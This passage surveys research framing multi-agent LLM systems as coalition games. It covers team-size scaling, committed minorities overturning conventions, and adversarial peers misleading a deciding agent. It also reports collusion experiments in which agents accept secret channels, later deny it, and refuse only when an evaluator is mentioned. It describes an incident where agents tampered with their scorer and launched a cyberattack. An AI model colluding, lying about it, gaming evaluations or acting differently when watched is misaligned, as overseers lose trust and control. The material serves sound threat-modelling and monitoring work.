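The parties must be able to check the outcome. OpenAI suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. If Kaplan is right, a developer could stay below an agreed limit while building a system the limit was meant to prevent.

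## Whether adding AI agents can make a team fail, from 2025

A coalition that can force an outcome can still force it after another agent in the game joins the coalition. Several experiments with AI agents seem to contradict this, because teams did worse when researchers added agents, sometimes worse than a single agent. The agents were language models that exchanged messages and, in some experiments, used tools such as a web browser.

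### Four agents pass and eight fail

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, built teams of one to eight agents that ran on the same language model. Each agent had its own personality, beliefs and expertise. The agents spoke in a fixed order for three rounds, reading everything said so far, and the first agent then gave the team's answer. Every team answered 17 questions from each of six subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and answered each question three times, for a total of 51 answers per subject.

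A larger team also has a longer conversation, and language models can lose track of long texts. Li and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with neutral filler text, so that every team had the same amount to read. With the model Qwen2.5-72B, they got the following results in abstract algebra. The last column uses a pass mark of 70%.

| Agents | Correct answers out of 51 | Accuracy | Value |
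|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 60.78% | 0 |
| 4 | 37 | 72.55% | 1 |
| 8 | 33 | 64.71% | 0 |

If the four agents were among the eight, they would be a sufficient coalition inside an insufficient one, which monotonicity rules out. The result depends on the pass mark, since all three teams pass at 60% and none does at 75%. It also depends on a difference of only four answers. If the answers were independent, two equally accurate teams would differ by four or more answers over a third of the time.

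Other drops in the same experiments are too large to dismiss this way. In formal logic, without the filler text, the model Llama-3.1-70B answered 30 of 51 questions correctly alone but only 13 with eight agents, which is about what guessing among four options would give. In philosophy, it scored 94.12% alone, 60.78% with four agents and 74.51% with eight. With a pass mark of 70%, the values for these three team sizes are 1, 0 and 1, so adding agents can also turn a failing team into a passing one.

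In one transcript, a team of three agents missed an easy answer. They had to find the zeros of x⁵ + 3x³ + x² + 2x modulo 5, which means trying the numbers 0 to 4. The zeros are 0 and 4. The agents checked 0 and 1 correctly, but then one of them tried 2 in a different polynomial, x³ + 2x + 1, and nobody noticed. This mistake did no harm by itself, because 2 is not a zero of either polynomial. But nobody tried 3 or 4, and the team answered that 0 was the only zero.

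### The full team and its best subset

Asking whether eight agents pass when all of them take part defines a different game from asking whether they could pass if some of them sat out.

In the *full-team game*, v(S) = 1 if the members of S reach the pass mark when they all take part under a fixed way of working. In the *best-subset game*,

v⁺(S) = the maximum of v(T) over all subsets T of S.

(The plus sign avoids confusion with the dual game v*.) Suppose again that the four agents who pass are among the eight.

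| Coalition | Full team, v | Best subset, v⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| the four agents | 1 | 1 |
| all eight agents | 0 | 1 |

The best-subset game is monotone for any v. If a coalition T contains S, every subset of S is also a subset of T, so T's maximum cannot be lower than S's. In the earlier example, where the bank locks the account if the administrator and the assistant are both logged in, v⁺ restores the original payment table because one of them can stay logged out.

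The proof that adding members never shrinks a coalition's forcing power assumes that the coalition can choose any joint plan, including one in which four members work and four do nothing. Li and colleagues' teams could not choose such a plan because the procedure made every agent speak in every round, so their results do not conflict with the proof.

The language model wrote new profiles for each team, and it was given the number of agents and instructions to make the last one aggressive. Strictly, then, the data do not show four particular agents failing after four others joined. A direct test would keep the same four profiles and add four more.

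Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, because their agents had no assigned roles and all ran on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. Any 64 members of a team of 100 were therefore much like a separate team of 64. The agents worked for 12 hours on problems such as speeding up programs for graphics chips, and shared notes in a forum. On all four tasks for which the researchers built teams this large, the average score was lower with 100 agents than with 64, even though each extra agent added its own 12 hours of computing.

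### Choosing who works

The best-subset game is the right model when someone can find a subset that works and keep the other agents from interfering. A company can stop an agent from interfering by closing its account or removing it from the conversation, but finding a subset that works can be harder.

Eight agents form 255 non-empty groups, and a hundred form about 10³⁰. A short test is also a poor way to choose among them. If all 255 groups had a true accuracy of 65%, about a quarter would still score 70% or more on 51 independent questions by luck, and the group with the best score might well score below 70% on the next test.

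*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, even when told who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views, especially in larger teams, which also gave them some protection against hostile members. The teams did not reach the value of their best subset, though a person outside the team could have reached it by using only the expert's answer.

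Choosing among results is much easier when a program can score them. Wang and colleagues divided 100 agents into ten teams of ten and kept the best team's result, which beat that of one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on the four tasks. Keeping the best of several independent results can never lower the score. If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the average is 5.4, the expected best of two runs chosen at random is 7.1, and the best of all five is 9.

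The best subset is often a small team rather than a single agent. In a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, one team of ten averaged 79.0 points, while the best of ten agents working separately averaged 69.1. Eight of the twelve tasks showed the same pattern, so testing only individual agents would often have missed the better option.

A scoring program can do better than v⁺, because it can choose which subset's answer to use for each problem. If two agents each solve 60% of problems, independently of each other, and a program can recognise a correct solution, together they solve 84% and pass a 70% mark that neither would pass alone. This works for code checked by tests and for formal proofs, but nobody has an equally reliable program for checking legal advice.

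Without such a program, one agent can decide how to use the others. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), a lead agent and its workers had to rebuild a program that they could run but whose code they could not see. The lead used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the workers used a cheaper model, Luna. The team beat Sol working alone when the lead was told to use the workers for planning, but it cost more and scored lower than Sol alone when the lead was told to use them for writing the code. The lead could have matched its solo score by writing all the code itself, but its instructions ruled that out.

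The useful team size also depended on the workers' job. In teams of up to 16 workers, adding planners kept raising the score, but adding coders or testers stopped helping beyond four. More coders split the program into more files, which the lead then had to fit together.

### What else changes with the size of the team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. They kept the total amount of computing fixed, so adding agents also left less for each one.

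The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their results without checking them. In a centralised team, one agent directed the others. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had both a director and some direct contact between the other agents. The table gives average success rates for two sets of tasks.

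| Tasks | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% | 35% |

With a pass mark of 50%, every kind of team passes at financial analysis, where a single agent fails, but fails at the planning tasks, where a single agent passes. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the work divides naturally. Separate agents can study a company's official filings, the news about it and its operations at the same time. But in Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Exchanging messages used up computing that the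 team needed for the task.

Fixing the total budget is fair for a company deciding how to spend it. But the team's failure then does not show that the added agents would be harmful if they came with their own resources. The comparison also leaves out what a team could do by letting one member use the whole budget. If the other members can give up their shares, the best-subset value of a Minecraft team is at least that of one agent.

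In *SILO-BENCH*, by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), the task grew with the team. Each agent held a separate part of the data, and the team had to compute something from all of it, such as the largest number or a sorted list. The study covered 30 tasks, three models, three ways of communicating and teams of 2 to 100 agents, in 1,620 runs. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model, succeeded in 62% of runs on the easiest level and 12% on the hardest. With 50 or more agents, the success rate on the hardest level was zero.

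Larger teams had more data to process, because each agent's part stayed the same size. A run also counted as a success only if every agent submitted the correct answer. If each agent were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, everyone in a team of 50 would be right 36% of the time, and everyone in a team of 100 would be right 13% of the time. The experimental results cannot refute monotonicity, because it applies to coalitions trying to bring about the same outcome, and 50 agents all sorting a list is a different outcome from 100 agents all sorting a list twice as long.

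Poor coordination still greatly reduced the teams' success. Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent. Teams of two running GPT-OSS-120B lost 15% to 49% of that agent's success rate, and teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the two harder levels. Choosing a subset would not help here, because every agent holds data that the others need. The team might do better if everyone sent their data to one agent, waited, and copied its answer. To include that plan in what the team can achieve, we would need to take the maximum over ways of working as well as over subsets.

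*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) reports how many tokens, or fragments of text, the models processed when teams of 1 to 32 agents were given web-development tasks. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on software projects, which is known for the idea that adding people can slow a project down. The number of tokens per agent was lowest at around eight agents, while the total kept rising as teams grew. The rising total is not evidence that larger teams failed more often, because token counts don't measure how good the software was. In a separate comparison, a team with a coordinator and specialist roles completed 84% of the required functions, against 51% for an existing system called MetaGPT, but that comparison did not vary team size.

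### Other models and other ways of organising

Some ways of organising a team handle added agents much better than others. In *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), each agent read at most two other agents' answers per round, whatever the team's size. As teams grew from four to nine agents, average accuracy rose slightly, by 1.5 points with one model and 1.8 points with another, so accuracy need not fall at these sizes. Li and colleagues also tried a debate format in which every agent could address all the others. With Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy in abstract algebra was 75% with four or five agents and 50% with six.

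Putting one agent in charge does not always help either. Centralised teams did best at financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but Wang and colleagues' teams of ten did worse when one agent assigned the work.

Whether adding agents helps also depends on the type of task. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies a classification that the psychologist Ivan Steiner developed for human groups. In a disjunctive task, one member's correct solution is enough for the group, so adding members can't hurt, provided the group recognises a correct solution. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' judgments, and one poor judge can make the average less accurate. Liu and colleagues' rule that every agent must be right describes what Steiner called a conjunctive task, in which each new member adds another chance of failure.

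Adding agents can still make a team of stronger models fail, but in different cases. The small 2024 models that Li and colleagues tested did worse with every increase in team size. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents rarely helped once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they report that this threshold predicted correctly in 94% of checks on two sets of programming and command-line tasks. They call it a practical rule, not a universal principle. The statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

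Wang and colleagues' results with a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also support this. Teams helped little on tasks that were easy for a single agent but helped a good deal on hard ones. As models improve, teams may stop being useful for today's tasks while remaining useful for harder ones. But no published threshold is reliable enough to predict what will happen with a new model and a new form of organisation.

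### A low score and an inability

A team may fail because its members cannot do the work or because they do not do it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated these two causes. Ten agents started with different pieces of information and needed four particular pieces to complete each task. They could ask each other for pieces and send them at no cost, keeping a copy. All had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

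Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204.

| Model | No automation | Requests automatic | Replies automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

When replies were automatic, the o3 agents could ask for information and complete tasks almost perfectly. When they had to reply themselves, they often failed to send what others had asked for, although sending it took only a message and they answered 60% of requests. GPT-4.1-mini did badly even when every request got a reply, so it probably lacked the skill to do the other parts of the work. If the outcome is "the group completes at least 100 tasks", both teams get a 0 in the full-team game, but only the GPT-4.1-mini team seems to have been unable to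 reach it.

A small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information, while explicit instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked skill. The experiment shows that the same ten agents can go from losing (0) to winning (1) when their instructions or incentives change. It does not test monotonicity, the condition that adding members never makes a winning group lose, because the number of agents was always ten.

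A pass mark can also understate what a team can do. A team that succeeds in 10% of attempts fails a 70% mark, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. That does little to help a customer who needs one correct tax return. But in an attack on a computer network, a single success may be enough and failures may have no consequences for the attacker, so scoring the team 0 would be seriously misleading.

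The choice between the two games similarly depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know whether its present team will finish a job should use the full-team game, because the whole team will work on the job. If it wants to know whether any group of its agents could steal its data, the best-subset game is safer, because agents that get in each other's way today might learn to leave some members out.

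## Groups of AI agents that sway or exploit the rest, from 2025

A small group of agents can sometimes get its way by making the same choice repeatedly until the others copy it. Its members need no special permissions and do not have to block anybody. A group can also benefit by working together against agents who assume that everyone is on the same side. Researchers have begun to measure both kinds of influence in groups of language models.

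### How a committed minority overturns a convention

The *naming game* models how conventions arise. Two agents meet, and each picks one of two words, such as "tall" or "short". They gain points if they pick the same word and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers only its most recent meetings, and no reward depends on the whole population agreeing. Even so, populations of language-model agents usually settle on one word.

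A *committed minority* is a set of agents that always pick the other word. If there are enough of them, everyone else eventually switches to that word. The *critical fraction* is the smallest share of the population that can cause this switch. It was 25% in an experiment with groups of people. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery and two colleagues found values from 2% to 67% in AI populations, depending on the language model.

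In those AI experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks where most could meet only a few others. Querying a language model at every meeting would have cost too much, so they used tables of how likely each of four models was to pick each word after any possible run of five meetings.

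At the start, all the ordinary agents agreed on one word. The researchers committed a fraction p of the agents to the other word, ran the simulation 200 times, and counted how often the population switched. They defined the critical fraction as the smallest p at which the population switched in at least half the runs.

This cut-off turns a probability into a simple game. If S is the set of committed agents,

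v(S) = 1 exactly when the population switches with probability at least 1/2.

Suppose 1,500 committed agents succeed in 90 of 200 runs and 1,600 succeed in 110. With a cut-off of one half, the smaller group gets a 0 and the larger a 1, although their success rates are 45% and 55%. The standard error for 200 runs is about 3.5 percentage points near one half, so another set of runs could easily change either value. The values also depend on the chosen cut-off. An operator who cannot accept even a 10% chance of a switch would set it at 10%, and smaller groups would then count as sufficient.

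Some results fit the model awkwardly. In 15 of the conditions that Passaro and colleagues tested, the convention collapsed without any committed agents. The empty coalition then has the value 1, so it makes no sense to ask who overturned the convention. In seven other conditions, the population switched only when every agent was committed, as under a unanimity rule.

The researchers looked for each threshold by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. This method works only under monotonicity, the assumption that a larger committed group is never less likely to succeed than a smaller one. The assumption is plausible because each added committed agent replaces one who might have kept using the old word.

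The value 1 is also a weaker guarantee here than in the models of strategies, where a sufficient coalition succeeds whatever the others do. A committed minority succeeds because the others keep to their usual habits. If the ordinary agents refused to change their word, no minority could win. Retraining the ordinary agents could therefore change the whole table, even if the committed agents stayed the same.

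### Counting heads and counting connections

When any agent can meet any other and all the ordinary agents have the same habits, only the number of committed agents matters. The game is then weighted, with one vote per agent. But the quota depends on which word the committed agents must displace, because language models are biased toward some words. The table gives the median critical fractions for such populations.

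| Model | To displace the preferred word | To displace the other word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |

At the median values for QwQ-32B, a group of 3,000 agents out of 10,000 could move the population to the word it prefers but could not move it away again. The group's size alone therefore does not determine its value.

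On a network, the committed agents' position also matters. Passaro and colleagues tried three placements on a network in which a few agents, the hubs, have far more connections than the rest. Each meeting takes place along a randomly chosen connection, so hubs take part in more meetings. The last column, calculated from the published figures on the network, gives the share of places in these meetings that the committed agents fill.

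| Committed agents | Median critical fraction | Agents out of 10,000 | Share of places in meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best connected | 2.6% | 260 | about 16% |
| chosen at random | 16.0% | 1,600 | 16% |
| the least connected | 34.9% | 3,490 | about 17% |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 13 when measured by number of agents, but are almost equal when measured by places in meetings. On a second network with more evenly spread connections, the medians were 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4%, and the same calculation gives about 13% for each. A weighted game in which each agent's weight is its number of connections therefore fits these medians well, while a game with equal weights does not.

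The fit may be worse for any particular population, because each median covers 88 combinations of model, word pair and direction. The researchers also tried only three placements, so they did not test, for example, whether hubs that have the same neighbours are less useful together.

The quota also changes with the network. When each agent had only four neighbours, the median fraction needed to displace the model's preferred word fell from 28.8% to 12.8% for Phi-4 but rose from 23.7% to 30.7% for Llama. Passaro and colleagues warn that tests in which every agent can meet every other may overstate how robust a population is, but for Llama's preferred words such tests would understate it.

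### Misleading one decision-maker

In many AI systems, a single agent collects other agents' opinions and then decides. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how easily those other agents can mislead it. The deciding agent read answers from five peers, some of which were adversaries instructed to argue for one particular wrong answer.

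The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about gender from BBQ, a test of social bias. The right answer to the unclear questions is "unknown", because the text does not give enough information to pick a person. In the clear questions, the text identifies the right person.

| Adversaries among the five peers | Unclear questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| 1 | 97.8% | 93.0% |
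| 2 | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 38.3% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 38.8% |

If the outcome is "accuracy falls below 70%", three adversaries are enough on the clear questions, but four are needed on the unclear ones. Most of the other models also held up against one or two adversaries and did much worse when three of the five peers were adversaries. On unclear questions about race, the accuracy of o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, fell from 98.6% with two adversaries to 66.8% with three.

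Unlike the experiments on team size, these always use the same five peers, and each row moves one more of them into the coalition. Accuracy falls at every step except for a rise of 0.4 points with the first adversary, which is too small to affect any value at a 70% mark. The results are therefore consistent with monotonicity. They don't show how much of the damage comes from adding an adversary and how much from losing an honest peer.

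Again, the number of adversaries only partly determines their influence. In one task, the deciding agent had to judge whether a request called for an outside tool. When this agent ran on Qwen2.5 14B, its accuracy fell to 8.8% against three adversaries on the same model, but was 39.0% against three on the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. Message length also had an effect on clear BBQ questions, where the 14B model's accuracy was about 10 points lower when a single adversary wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence.

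The deciding agent may have deferred partly because its prompt told it to choose its answer "based on the responses generated by other agents". An agent told to check the text first might be harder to mislead.

### Forecasting the effect of an attack

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) asked whether an operator could predict a minority's influence before any attack. In their experiment, twelve agents monitor a computer network and must either dismiss a security alert or pass it to a person. The agents meet in pairs and remember their last five meetings. Adversarial agents always dismiss the alert.

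Suppose that k of the twelve agents are adversaries and that the honest ones dismiss the alert with probability m. A randomly chosen agent then dismisses it with probability

φ = [(12 − k)m + k] / 12.

With four adversaries and m = 0.654, for example, φ is (8 × 0.654 + 4)/12 = 0.77. An honest agent therefore sees dismissals more often than honest agents make them. Logs from a period without adversaries provide the rates at which an honest agent dismisses the alert after seeing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 dismissals in its last five meetings. Averaging those rates, weighted by how likely each count is when each partner dismisses with probability φ, gives a new value of m. The forecast is the value of m for which the new value equals the old one.

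| Adversaries | Forecast dismissal rate of honest agents | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

Magistrali and Shani fixed these forecasts before running the attacks. The errors are below one percentage point, but the test they had set allowed errors of up to five points, so guessing 65% every time would also have passed. The same method stayed within five points for populations of up to 48 agents, but tended to predict slightly too many dismissals.

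Tests on a single agent would have been less useful. A lone agent dismissed two similar alerts 39% and 34% of the time. In populations without adversaries whose members could not see each other's reasons, the dismissal rate for the second alert was 28 percentage points higher than for the first.

To turn such rates into a yes-or-no outcome, Magistrali and Shani call a population *captured* when at least 75% of its honest agents dismiss the alert for three rounds in a row. This definition makes it hard to compare coalitions. With four adversaries, capture requires six of the eight honest agents, or 75%. With five, it requires six of seven, or 86%. Captures could therefore become rarer with a fifth adversary even if the adversaries' influence had grown. An outcome such as "at least ten of the twelve agents dismiss" would avoid this problem because it describes the same event for every coalition.

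The definition of the outcome also needs a time limit. When honest agents could see one another's reasons, six adversaries captured none of four populations within 20 rounds, but captures did occur in a separate set of runs that lasted 60 rounds. Capture is also not necessarily permanent. After the researchers removed or replaced the adversaries, the average dismissal rate returned towards its earlier level, even after 30 rounds of attack, so a coalition that can cause a wave of dismissals may have to stay in place to sustain it.

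Letting honest agents share their reasons had mixed effects. For one alert, three adversaries who argued their case raised the dismissal rate by 21 points when honest agents' reasons were hidden, but lowered it by 2 points when those reasons were visible. In a later test with a different alert and six adversaries, visible reasons again reduced the effect of the attack, but they also made honest agents dismiss more alerts before the attack began, and those populations were captured sooner.

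### What counts as collusion

A committed minority may gain nothing from its success, but *collusion* usually means that some agents cooperate to benefit themselves at the expense of others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) lists collusion as one of three ways in which multi-agent systems fail. The other two are conflict and miscoordination, in which agents cooperate too little.

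A general mathematical definition comes from Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2023 workshop paper on agents that learn and see only part of their situation. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, express its core as a comparison of payoffs. Let π describe how everyone behaves normally and π′ how they behave when coalition C works together. Uⱼ is the payoff of agent j. The coalition colludes if

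Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for each j in C, and Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for each i outside C.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead defines collusion by the purpose of the system. The agents are supposed to maximise a joint score, and a coalition is collusive if its choices lower that score by at least some amount Δ compared with normal operation. The two definitions can classify the same coalition differently. Suppose three agents normally get 4 points each, the joint score is the total, and agents 1 and 2 form a coalition.

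| Points for agents 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Members gain and the outsider loses | Total falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 1 | 11 | yes | yes |
| 5, 5, 2 | 12 | yes | no |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | no | yes |

The second row shows pure redistribution, which a company that cares only about the total might not notice. The third could be sabotage or a mistake by two agents. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they infer collusion from behaviour rather than intent.

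Whether cooperation counts as collusion also depends on whose interests set the standard. *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI model that always refuses to collude. The model might refuse to help a user hack into anything, because that would be colluding with the user against the system's owner. According to the post, this principle is coherent, though it would get in the way of many tasks.

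### Plans without results

Nakamura and colleagues use *regret* to measure how well a coalition does. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have had, given what everyone else did, minus the reward it got. An agent that takes a task worth 6 points when one worth 10 was open to it has a regret of 4. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the members. If the members average 1 and the outsiders average 4, the advantage is 3. Overall regret is a separate measure of how far the whole team falls short of its best possible joint score.

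The main experiment used 19 language models. The researchers gave two agents in a team a private channel, without suggesting that they use it against anyone, and compared the team's results with and without the channel. A language model also read the conversations and scored them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

The private channel made the agents talk more like colluders, raising this score by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. It did not reliably help them do better than the others. Its effect on coalition advantage was 0.31, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so it may have had no effect. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but 11 or more would rise about a third of the time if the channel made no difference and each model were equally likely to go up or down.

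GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. Over 50 runs, the average rise in advantage was 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers chose this model for further testing because its first results were high, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

When the researchers explicitly told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. Yet some pairs still achieved little. They made a plan and then often chose actions that did not carry it out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Agents running on Kimi K2 passed over better choices and gained no significant advantage, even when they could choose their tasks before everyone else. In other runs, attempts to persuade outsiders backfired because both members went after the same task. In the worst case, the coalition's regret was 2.77 times what it had been without persuasion.

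A coalition's success also depended on who belonged to it. In a simulated hospital, most agents ran departments, and one, the provisioner, distributed shared supplies. Some coalitions were told to harm the hospital's overall performance, however much their own results suffered. Those that included the provisioner raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for ordinary teams. Coalitions of departments running on Kimi K2 reached only 0.07. If the outcome is overall regret above 0.10, the coalitions with the provisioner were sufficient to bring it about, but those Kimi K2 departments were not. The researchers recommend closer monitoring of agents with this much influence.

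### Offers, refusals and alliances

Whereas Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a private channel, Zeng and Rudzicz let agents choose whether to have one. In a bluffing card game, an agent could accept a secret channel or a secret strategic hint, which it would share with one partner of its choice. The offer stated that the channel or hint was unfair to the other players. The partner could also refuse, so either agent could veto the alliance.

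Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Accepting an offer did not always produce an alliance.

| Model receiving the offer | Accepts the channel | Alliance forms | Accepts the hint | Alliance forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
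| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were as willing as Gemini to form alliances. Their attempts failed because they usually chose Claude as their partner, and Claude always refused.

Alliances that did form could be very effective. In tests with four small open models, members of an alliance with a secret channel went from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game in the card game. The share of plays they challenged, out of those they could, fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, in line with their promises not to challenge each other. Nobody tested how GPT-4.1 and Claude would have played together, so the refusals show only that the two did not form an alliance.

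How often the models accepted the tools depended on the wording of the offer and on their instructions, although what the tools could do stayed the same. When the offer was neutral and did not mention unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, accepted the channel in 6% of trials when the offer called it unfair and in all of them when it did not. GPT-4.1 accepted the unfair hint in 100% of trials when instructed to maximise its score, but in only 14% without that instruction.

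Agents that agreed to collude do not reliably admit it when asked afterwards. In 456 follow-up trials with four newer models, agents that had accepted a secret tool denied it 72 times, almost always when the observer could not check the record.

### Able, willing and successful

These experiments separate two questions that a single 1 or 0 leaves together. A coalition that would succeed may never form, and one that forms may fail. In probabilities,

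chance of successful collusion = chance that the coalition forms × chance that it succeeds if it forms.

If an alliance forms 3% of the time and then succeeds 90% of the time, its overall chance of success is 2.7%. An alliance that always forms but succeeds only 2.7% of the time has the same overall chance, but the remedies differ. Training agents to refuse invitations would help most in the first system, where the coalition is already capable. In the second, the members are already willing and may need only better tools or more practice to succeed more often. A table of sufficient coalitions would mark the first as 1 and, at most cut-offs for the success rate, the second as 0.

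A low chance that any given pair of agents will form an alliance gives less protection in a large population, because there are more pairs that could form one. A hundred agents make 4,950 possible pairs. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of forming an alliance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alliance would be about 99%. Real chances are not independent, since copies of one model may all refuse or all accept.

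Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, note that collusion is stable only if the members can notice cheating and credibly punish it, and that weak outside monitoring helps it thrive. They also distinguish explicit collusion, which involves communication or an agreement, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match one another's moves. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion in their tests, but an audit of messages would not reveal a tacit arrangement.

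### Laboratory games and a real incident

One objection is that these experiments mostly show language models following instructions. Ko and colleagues prompted their adversaries to argue for wrong answers. Magistrali and Shani's agents earned 100 points for matching a partner and lost 50 for differing, so conforming was part of their instructions. Zeng and Rudzicz gave agents a ready-made way to cheat in a game. Deployed agents usually have other instructions and work on longer tasks, often with tools and people to check them.

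The objection is strongest against the percentages. A critical fraction of 16% in a word game does not mean that 16% of a company's agents could change its policy. The objection is weaker against findings about which factors matter, such as the position of the committed agents or the leverage of the provisioner, because those findings come from comparing groups under the same instructions.

Laboratory results could also understate the risk if models behave better when they detect signs of a test. In Zeng and Rudzicz's trials, Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted the neutrally described channel when the prompt did not mention an evaluator. It always refused when the prompt mentioned one, even if the prompt added that the evaluator could not see the decision.

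A real incident, which nobody had set up as a game about collusion, is evidence against part of the objection. In July 2026, according to Passaro and colleagues, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while working on a benchmark. They coordinated projects to tamper with the program that scored them, and this led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Large groups of agents can evidently succeed in working together against the purpose of the system they are part of.

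The incident does not confirm all of the laboratory findings. The LessWrong post cites an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to avoid detection by people. The incident is therefore much better evidence of harmful cooperation than of secret alliances.

It also gives little idea of how many agents such an attack needs. At most, it shows that 1,200 agents were enough under those conditions. Fifty agents, or one with the right access, might also have been enough. Zeng and Rudzicz cite OpenAI's report, which attributes the attack mainly to a single internal research model. If all copies of a model count as one agent, the coalition was far smaller than 1,200.

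## Measuring which agents and people suffice in deployed systems, 2026

Operators can estimate in advance how few agents an attack would require by examining what each agent is allowed to do and whose approval it needs. In August and September 2026, two groups of researchers published methods for this. Both produce a list of minimal sufficient coalitions, but they differ in what counts as one agent.

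### From routes to coalitions

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) starts from a single action, such as signing a particular message with a particular key. The analyst lists every route by which the action could occur, including the normal procedure, software updates, password recovery, emergency overrides and maintenance modes. For each route, the analyst notes every step that somebody could perform or refuse, and who controls that step.

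In one example, C sends commands to a signing device, B controls the part that accepts them and produces signatures, and A controls the device's software updates.

| Route | Steps | Parties it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | C sends a command; B accepts it and signs | {B, C} |
| maintenance | A installs maintenance software and uses it to sign | {A} |

The minimal sufficient coalitions are {A} and {B, C}, as in the payment game. A can sign alone, so neither B nor C can prevent a signature, though someone who looked only at the ordinary route would think each could.

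Let R(w) be the set of parties that route w requires. A coalition X is sufficient exactly when

R(w) ⊆ X for at least one route w.

If X meets this condition, so does every coalition Y that contains X, because R(w) ⊆ X ⊆ Y, so monotonicity follows from the definition. Deleting every R(w) that contains a smaller one leaves the minimal sufficient coalitions.

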